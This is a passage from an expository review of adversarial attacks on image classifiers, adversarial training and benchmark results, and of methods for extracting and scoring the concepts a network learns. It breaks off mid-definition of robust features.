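# Explaining the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks Through the Concepts They Learn

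## Adversarial attacks, robustness and what a concept-level explanation would have to show

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately changed so that a neural network answers wrongly, although a person would still answer as before. The best-studied cases are photographs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture of a robin that the image classifier VGG-19 labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. After each pixel is changed by less than 4/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, VGG-19 misclassifies the bird. Nearly all standard networks, which are trained on ordinary data, fail like this. Robust networks, most of which were trained with attacked images, keep many of their correct answers under attack.

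Researchers still disagree about why the two differ. Some explanations are based on the concepts a network has learned, meaning recurring patterns in its internal processing. This idea is about as old as the research on attacks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote that vulnerable classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the correct label. That was mostly a figure of speech in 2014, but researchers can now try to test it using methods that extract concepts from a network's activations (the numbers a layer produces for a given input).

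### What the attacker may do

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. For a classifier $f$ and an original image $x$, represented as a list of pixel values, $x' = x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if $f(x') \neq f(x)$ while $\|x' - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon$. Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $p$ determines how its size is measured, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. Most work on images uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 then lets the attacker change every value at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, and it lets the attacker use much of the budget on a few pixels.

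The budget is a substitute for the human judgment in the definition. Researchers assume that a small enough change cannot stop a picture of a robin from looking like one, so they don't ask a person to check each altered picture. This assumption mostly holds, but the benchmark figures below include some exceptions.

Attackers differ in aim and in knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. A common black-box method is to build adversarial examples on a substitute network and try them on the target.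 This often works because networks with different architectures, trained on different parts of the data, tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples. Any explanation of vulnerability has to be consistent with this effect, called transfer, because a flaw peculiar to one network's weights would not carry over to another's.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that doesn't involve concepts. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products and decides by the total. If an attacker may change each of $n$ values by at most $\varepsilon$, the most damaging choice is to raise every value with a positive weight and lower every value with a negative weight. Each change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight.

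A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the average weight has size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255 (about 0.031), changing one value moves the score by only about 0.0003. Changing every value in the direction that counts against the correct class moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, which is enough to misclassify an image that sat 0.5 on the right side of the decision threshold. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.02 (taking all weights to be equally large). So a classifier can be quite insensitive to noise and still fail against a chosen perturbation of the same size. The gap widens with resolution, because the chosen shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels and the random one only with its square root.

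For truly linear models this is just arithmetic, and the effect is drastic. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had an error of 99% after such an attack, at a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The images are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them.) For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed treating the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, as if it were linear near the image. That gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

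$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct label. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. The attack needs only one gradient computation. On handwritten digits, again with a budget of 0.25, it made a network with no special training misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

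A linear attack can succeed on a deep network even if linearity is not what makes the network vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested the theory that it is. Many networks divide the input space into regions and behave exactly linearly within each one, so on the strict version of the theory, an image and its FGSM counterpart should share a region. They do not, and the path towards the attacked image is significantly more non-linear than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version, but it may not rule out a looser one, since neighbouring regions can have similar gradients and small changes could still add up across them.

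The second gap, which matters more for concepts, is that the arithmetic gives the size of the effect but doesn't explain what the weights respond to. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the optimal perturbation for 3s and 7s had no recognisable connection with the difference between the two digits. Explaining why a trained classifier relies on such patterns requires knowing what it has learned.

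### Iterated attacks and adversarial training

Where the loss curves, one big step is a crude way to climb it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. It became the standard attack through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

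where $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, in the $\ell_\infty$ case all those that change no value by more than $\varepsilon$. The symbol $\Pi_{x+S}$ stands for projection: after each step, any pixel value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original goes back to the nearest allowed value. $L$, $\theta$ and $y$ mean what they meant before. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

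PGD can get stuck on a local peak of the loss, so it might miss a better attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, so the researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The similar losses are an empirical regularity, and later evaluators have kept looking for exceptions.

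The same paper gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding, for fixed weights, the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, each training step attacks a batch of images with PGD, using the network's current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. The quality of the inner attack matters, because networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters, because small networks trained against PGD sometimes collapsed into giving the same answer for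 every image, although they could learn the ordinary task.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' wide network got 95.2% right after ordinary training. The adversarially trained version got 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. In black-box tests, attacks built on an independently trained robust copy lowered the robust network's accuracy to 64.2%, while attacks built on a copy with ordinary training left it at 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on unaltered images. The robust network hardly reacts to whatever those latter attacks exploit in the standard one. This fits the idea that the two networks respond to different things in an image, but it doesn't show what those things are.

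The drop from 95.2% to 87.3% is typical. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where figures existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust models were less accurate on unaltered images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of picture in 100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), all for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Adversarial training also takes more computation. With the usual ten-step attack, each training iteration needs about nine times as much as a regular one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

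### Where robust accuracy stands in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It depends on the attack used, because a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes refined versions of PGD and one method that needs no gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack and also invites attacks tailored to particular defences.

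Those extra attacks are needed because AutoAttack alone can overestimate robustness. One defence, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, scored 18.50% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 but only 7.40% after further attack runs. MeanSparse, a later add-on for networks that are already robust, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% after further attacks and lost the top place. The table gives the best current results and a standard network for comparison.

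| Benchmark and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard network | 94.78% | 0.0% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, best robust network | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255, best robust network | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet, 4/255, top of leaderboard | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

The leaderboard does not fully reflect progress on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack with a billion-parameter model trained on more than a billion images. Progress on the leaderboard itself has been slow, and as of July 2026 Bunzel found no model on it newer than 2024.

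Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images and estimated how much further scaling would help. Their fitted curves flatten near 90% accuracy under attack, which is also about human level, and reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. In a small study, people disagreed with the original label on around a tenth of the images that AutoAttack had altered, because those images no longer looked like the labeled class. For these images, the assumption that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged fails. A network that changes its answer on one of them has not made a mistake, so an analysis of how attacks affect concepts should exclude them.

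### What would count as an explanation

In this literature, a concept is a recurring pattern in a network's processing that some extraction method isolates, often as a direction in a layer's activation space. In a classifier of animal photographs, for example, activations might move along one direction whenever black and white stripes appear, and that movement might raise the score for "zebra". Other concepts, such as a faint texture that happens to correlate with zebra photographs, may match no human idea.

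Claims that link concepts to robustness come in three grades, and they need different evidence.

A descriptive explanation shows that robust and standard networks learn different sets of concepts. For example, the robust ones might have more concepts for shapes and fewer for fine textures. Such differences are fairly easy to find but hard to interpret, because adversarial training changes several things at once. The robust network is usually less accurate on ordinary images, and it may have been trained on hundreds of millions of extra images. Either difference could change its concepts for reasons unrelated to attacks, so a convincing comparison needs standard networks matched for data and, as far as possible, for accuracy.

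A robust network's concepts may also differ from human ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures, each labelled differently by two of four robust ImageNet classifiers, and had 60 people choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made with it, partly because exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers can match a given person's choice. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

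A predictive explanation goes further by using the concept set alone to predict which networks or inputs will resist an attack before anyone runs it. These predictions have to be better than those from simpler measures. If half the networks in a sample had adversarial training, any measure that detects adversarial training will correlate with robustness, whether or not it captures what makes the networks robust. An explanation can also be used to predict the form of the attack. In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues used the overlap between concept directions to calculate the best perturbation, then compared it with the one PGD produced. The average cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score about 0.

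An interventional explanation identifies something in the concept set that changes robustness when altered. One might delete a concept, stop the network from using it, or force concepts to share directions, as Stevinson and colleagues did by inserting a narrow layer. Adversarial training is not such an intervention, because it changes both concepts and robustness, and the first change need not cause the second. Altering an arbitrary direction by the same amount should not have the same effect; otherwise the effect is not specific to the concept. Any gain in robustness must also survive attacks designed for the altered network, since a change that only makes gradients less useful to the attacker can look like robustness, as it did with the defence that fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

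The grades cannot be strictly ranked, because the kind of network matters as much as the grade. An intervention in a toy network can be cleaner than any prediction about a large network and still be weak evidence about the large one.

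## How concepts are extracted from a network

In every extraction method, a researcher picks one layer of a trained network, runs many images through the network and records the layer's activations, so that each image or image patch becomes a row of numbers. The methods differ in what they extract from these rows and in how much a person has to decide beforehand. These choices limit which differences between robust and standard networks a researcher can find.

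### Labelling single units

The simplest possibility is that individual units match things people can name. In a convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier, a unit applies one small filter at every position in the image. Its output is an activation map, a coarse grid showing how strongly the unit responds at each position. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images with labels for over a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most of these concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels.

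For each unit $k$, the method first finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above that level, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region of image $x$ marked as concept $c$, the score for the pair is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

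The score is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the images. A unit counts as a detector if its score for any label is above 0.04, and it gets the label with the highest score. This cut-off is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it by sharing about 8% of their area, but Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs ranked networks in the same order.

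The result is a list of labelled units and a count of the distinct concepts among them. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, colours and textures dominate the first layers, and more objects and parts appear in the last convolutional layer. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in that last layer and 37% in the first. They accepted 91% of the labels written by people in the last layer and 82% in the first.

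The method can find only concepts that somebody has labelled. An attacker might exploit a faint texture that happens to predict the class, but Broden has no label for such a texture. The method also misses concepts spread over several units. Bau and colleagues showed how much the results depend on examining single units. They rotated a layer's activation space at random and undid the rotation in the next layer, which left the network's outputs unchanged. The rotated network had 80% fewer distinct detectors. Single units are therefore better places to look for concepts than random directions, but the number of detectors can change drastically while the network's behaviour, including its robustness, stays the same.

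### Testing a concept that a person has chosen

A concept activation vector can represent a concept that is spread over many units. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which the user supplies examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images for contrast. A few dozen examples can be enough. The method records the activations of both sets at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the separating plane and points towards the examples of the concept.

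A vector of this kind shows that the layer contains information about stripes, though the network might not use it. To measure use, Kim and colleagues compute how fast the score for a class changes when the activations move a little in the concept's direction:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation of image $x$ at the chosen layer and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a score for class $k$. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, repeats this for all images $X_k$ of the class and reports the share with a positive result:

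$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

The linear classifier will produce a vector even if the "concept" is a random set of images. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain it, typically 500 times, against different random images and accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ from 0.5. In widely used image classifiers, the accepted concepts included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

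The test guards against noise, but it doesn't establish that the vector represents the intended concept, because the vector captures whatever separates the two sets of examples. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because the photographs of CEOs contained suits and ties. The user also has to think of the concept first, which seriously limits the method when the aim is to find out what a vulnerable network responds to.

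### Finding concepts without labels

Automated concept-based explanation, or ACE, was an early attempt to find concepts without having the user choose them. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) took 50 images of one class and segmented each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture concepts ranging from textures to whole objects. They resized each segment, padded it with grey and passed it through the classifier on its own. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then grouped the segments into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations. They kept the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre, dropped clusters that came from very few images and ranked the rest by TCAV score.

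People found the resulting groups coherent. Participants asked to spot the odd one out among six images were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts labelled by hand. One unexpected finding was that the players' jerseys were more important than the ball for the class "basketball". When Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training images, 48 contained a jersey.

Cutting fifty images this way yields about 7,250 segments, of which ACE keeps at most 1,000. ACE can also split what looks like one concept into several, as it did with wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces. It assigns each segment to exactly one group, so a patch with both fur and grass has to count as one or the other.

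Matrix factorization removes that last restriction. Let $A$ be the table of activations, with a row for each image or patch and a column for each unit. The method looks for a small set of concept directions, the columns of a matrix $W$, and a table of weights $U$ such that

$$A \approx U W^\top$$

Each row of $A$ is then roughly a weighted sum of concept directions. An example with three units and four patches can be done by hand. Suppose the activation rows are (2,0,1), (4,0,2), (0,3,0) and (2,3,1), and the two concepts are (2,0,1) and (0,3,0). The first patch is one unit of the first concept, so its weights are (1,0). The second is twice the first concept, so (2,0). The third is the second concept alone, (0,1), and the fourth is the sum of both, (1,1). In matrix form:

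$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&0&1\\ 4&0&2\\ 0&3&0\\ 2&3&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\ 2&0\\ 0&1\\ 1&1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&1\\ 0&3&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eight weights and two directions reproduce the twelve activations exactly. If the first concept were "fur" and the second "grass", the fourth patch would contain both.

K-means with two clusters does worse on the same table. It puts the first two patches in one group and the last two in another, and replaces each patch with the average of its group. The third and fourth patches both become (1,3,0.5), so the difference between grass alone and grass with fur disappears.

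More than one pair of concepts can give a perfect reconstruction. The directions (2,3,1) and (2,−3,1) also rebuild all four rows exactly. The first row is half of the first direction plus half of the second, and the third row is half of the first minus half of the second. Ruling out such solutions requires a further constraint. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in $U$ or $W$, so concepts cannot cancel each other. In this example, that leaves only the original pair, apart from their scale, since doubling a concept and halving its weights gives the same reconstruction.

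*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the methods without labels all solve this one problem under different constraints. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) makes the same point and adds that networks built to decide through named concepts fit a similar template. K-means requires each row of $U$ to have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Principal component analysis, or PCA, requires the concept directions to be perpendicular and picks those along which the activations vary most. The table compares the three methods on the last layer before the output of ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Instability is how much the concepts change when the method is applied to a different part of the data. Lower is better for both instability and error.

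| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zero weights | Instability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | Fel, Boutin and colleagues |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | Fel, Boutin and colleagues |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | Fel, Boutin and colleagues |

PCA provably gives the best reconstruction, but its concepts are the least stable, and all of them are active in every image. It can also miss a concept that all the images share. For example, if every picture of a dog shows the head, "head" varies little and PCA may leave it out. NMF is a compromise, and most later work on image classifiers has used it.

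Two NMF methods appear often in this literature. The first is invertible concept-based explanation (ICE), from *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020). ICE treats each position in a layer's activation maps as a row of $A$, so it needs no segments. Because the factorization can be reversed, Zhang and colleagues could feed the reconstructed activations to the rest of the network and count how often its prediction changed. With 30 or more concepts per class, the classifier lost 2 to 5 percentage points of accuracy.

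The second method is CRAFT (concept recursive activation factorization), by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022). It takes the images that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, and factorizes the activations of random crops from them. For a new image, it keeps the concept directions fixed and finds the non-negative weights that best fit the image's activations. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concept's parts.

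CRAFT can explain individual mistakes. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, and the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, which are both common in pictures of people shovelling. In a larger test, participants studied explanations and then predicted the network's answers on new images. For huskies and wolves, CRAFT made them 1.53 times as accurate as people without explanations, compared with 1.15 times for ACE. For two similar species of fox, CRAFT made them slightly less accurate than people without explanations, with a ratio of 0.87.

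### Sparse autoencoders

The factorizations above usually find a few dozen concepts for one class at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for thousands or millions of concepts across everything a layer processes. Researchers first applied them widely to language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE to split a layer of 512 neurons in a very small model into more than 4,000 concept directions, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that published the work. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) noted the practical advantages that the method needs only unlabelled activations and takes far less computation than training the original model.

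An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of concept activities $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

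ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the two vectors $b$ are learned offsets. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a concept direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimizes

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of all concept activities, and it pushes most of them to zero, so that only a few concepts describe any one activation. The vector $z$ corresponds to a row of $U$ in the factorization, but a trained encoder computes it directly.

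The penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of concepts, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose that only one concept is active, with true strength $a$ along a direction of length 1. The SAE then minimizes $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the best choice is $z = a - \lambda/2$, or 0 if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, it records a strength of 4 as 3.5 and anything weaker than 0.5 as 0. This bias is a problem if attackers exploit faint patterns, as some explanations of adversarial vulnerability propose. Gao and colleagues avoid shrinkage with a variant called TopK, which has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activities.

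Rewarding sparsity also creates a less obvious problem. Suppose the SAE in the four-patch example has room for a third direction, (2,3,1), with all directions scaled to length 1. It can then describe the fourth patch with the original two concepts, at a total activity of about 2.24 + 3 = 5.24, or with the new direction alone, at about 3.74. Both descriptions are equally accurate, so the sparsity reward favours the second. The SAE would then record "fur on grass" as its own concept, with both "fur" and "grass" at zero. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe related failures in practice in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They explain how a specialised concept can replace a broader one, and they warn against reading an inactive concept as missing information. When a concept switches off under attack, another concept may therefore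 still represent the same information.

The number of concepts allowed at once also affects how many are recovered. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an artificial test with 128 known concepts, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active at a time but only 23.4% with 50. Nobody knows the right number for a real network.

The hidden layer can be from twice to over 100 times as wide as the layer it describes (*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, 2026). No person can inspect that many entries, so researchers usually collect the inputs that activate an entry most and ask a language model what they have in common. The model's answers can be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention an entry that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" still got a high score.

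Gao and colleagues also trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4, a large language model. When they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares this loss with the loss when the layer's activations are all set to zero. Zeroing a layer harms predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

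SAEs have since moved to image models, where they find object parts, textures and other attributes. The general measures of error and sparsity carry over, but *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that tests of what the concepts mean have to be adapted to images. (Another line of work needs no directions at all and treats the joint effects of several input parts as the concepts.)

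### Scoring a concept's effect on the output

An extracted concept may have no effect on the network's output, so each method needs a measure of importance. ACE uses the TCAV score, and ICE uses the average of the derivatives that score is based on. If only averaging and one linear step separate the layer from the output, the derivative is the same for every image, so the average is exact. At earlier layers the derivative varies from image to image, and gradients in large image classifiers are noisy.

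Another weakness of the TCAV score is that it counts only the sign of a concept's effect, not its size. Suppose a class score is the weight of concept 2 plus twice the weight of concept 1. Both derivatives are always positive, so both concepts get the maximum TCAV score of 1, although concept 1 has twice the effect. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a study of attacks on concept-based tools, uses a version that averages the size of the derivative instead.

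CRAFT measures importance by making larger changes. It multiplies each concept's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and records the output $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_i$ is the random multiplier for concept $i$ and $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others. In words, one holds the other concepts fixed, measures how much the output varies with concept $i$, averages this over many settings of the others and divides by the total variance. In the example just given, for an image that contains both concepts with weight 1, the variances are in the ratio 4 to 1 and the indices are 0.8 and 0.2.

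The index also covers joint effects. If the output were the product of the two concepts, so that neither had any effect without the other, each would score 4/7. The scores add up to more than 1 because each includes the joint effect. Fel, Picard and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance on more than 100,000 images, and the class score fell faster when they ranked the concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score.

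All experiments that rebuild an activation from its concepts share a hazard. The reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing the activation changes the output even if nobody touches a concept. For SAEs, Lamsiyah and colleagues give a simple remedy, which is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

$$x' = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z' - z)$$

Here $z'$ is the edited list of activities. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place, so any change in the output comes from the edit.

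### When a good reconstruction misleads

Factorization minimizes the distance between the original and rebuilt activations and treats all directions in activation space alike, but the classifier's output is more sensitive to some directions than others. Suppose a method rebuilds (2,3,1) as (2,3,0.9), a squared error of only 0.01. If the next layer multiplies the third number by 50, the class score shifts by 5. Adversarial examples exploit the same effect at the input, where a small change in a sensitive direction can change the output a lot. The small variation that factorization drops could therefore be the part an attacker uses.

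Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, measured how often this happens. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and passed the reconstructed activations to its final layer. For the class "train", CRAFT's reconstructions kept only 40% of the answers correct. FACE, their own method, adds a second term to NMF:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|A - UW^\top\|_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^\top)\big)$$

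The first term is the usual squared error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class probabilities that the rest of the network, $h$, computes from the original activations and those it computes from the rebuilt ones. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and here $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. With this term, all the answers in the test stayed correct.

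The ImageNet results show that lower reconstruction error doesn't always bring closer agreement. For ResNet-34, ICE had the lowest squared error (0.296, against 0.451 for CRAFT and 0.497 for FACE) but the highest divergence (0.359, against 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.220 for FACE). Bhusal and colleagues also deleted the most important concepts one by one and scored how fast accuracy fell, with higher scores for faster falls. FACE scored 0.891 and CRAFT 0.752. When they instead added concepts to a blank activation, FACE scored 0.969 and CRAFT 0.932. The choice of method can also change the explanation. For rabbits, CRAFT's top concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body.

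Part of this gain is expected because FACE fits its concepts to the classifier's predictions, and both scores depend on what the classifier predicts from rebuilt activations. The mathematical guarantee is also loose. A standard inequality limits the total difference in class probabilities to $\sqrt{2 \cdot \mathrm{KL}}$, so a divergence of 0.220 allows an average difference of 0.66, where 2 would be complete disagreement. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people find FACE's concepts easier or harder to understand. They also used only correctly classified images, and a concept set that reproduces the classifier's predictions on those may still miss what changes under attack.

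### Matching concepts

To say that an attack or a training method changed a concept, one has to identify the same concept with and without that attack or method. Within one layer of one network, the usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vector (2,0,1) has a similarity of 1 with (4,0,2), 0 with (0,3,0), and about 0.6 with (2,3,1). For two sets of concepts, an assignment algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the best overall match. Fel, Boutin and colleagues obtained the instability figures by extracting concepts from different subsets of the data and pairing them this way.

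Cosine similarity is of no use between separately trained networks. Their layers may differ in width, and even where the widths agree, the third unit of one has no special relation to the third unit of the other. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, compare the places in the image where concepts appear. They extract concepts from each network with ICE and run the same test images through both. For every concept and image they make a saliency map of where the concept is active, scale it to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to a common size and keep the region above 0.25. The similarity of two concepts is the average intersection over union of their regions:

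$$\mathrm{UCS}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathrm{IoU}(M_i^k, M_j^k)$$

where $M_i^k$ is the region of concept $i$ in test image $k$ and $N$ is the number of images. For concepts that a person has named, they use a different method. They train a concept activation vector in each network, measure how similar each test image's activation is to it, and check whether the two networks rank the images alike. Three object detectors with quite different architectures turned out to have similar concepts, at similar relative depths.

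Two concepts whose regions overlap in an image respond to the same place, but not necessarily to the same feature. For example, one network might detect the outline of a cat's ear and another the texture of its fur, and their regions would largely overlap. Comparing robust and standard networks by overlap could therefore match a shape concept with a texture concept and miss the kind of difference the comparison was meant to find.

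## The claim that robustness depends on which features a network learned

Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why trained networks respond to patterns that people cannot recognise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns do predict the correct label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a faint texture that is common in pictures of frogs is as good a clue as bulging eyes. On this view, the attacker alters genuine clues, and the network's only fault is relying on clues that are easy to alter.

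### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions assume two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is $\rho$-useful, for a positive number $\rho$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution the data come from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label, so a high average means that the feature predicts the label well. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for a positive $\gamma$, if

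$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

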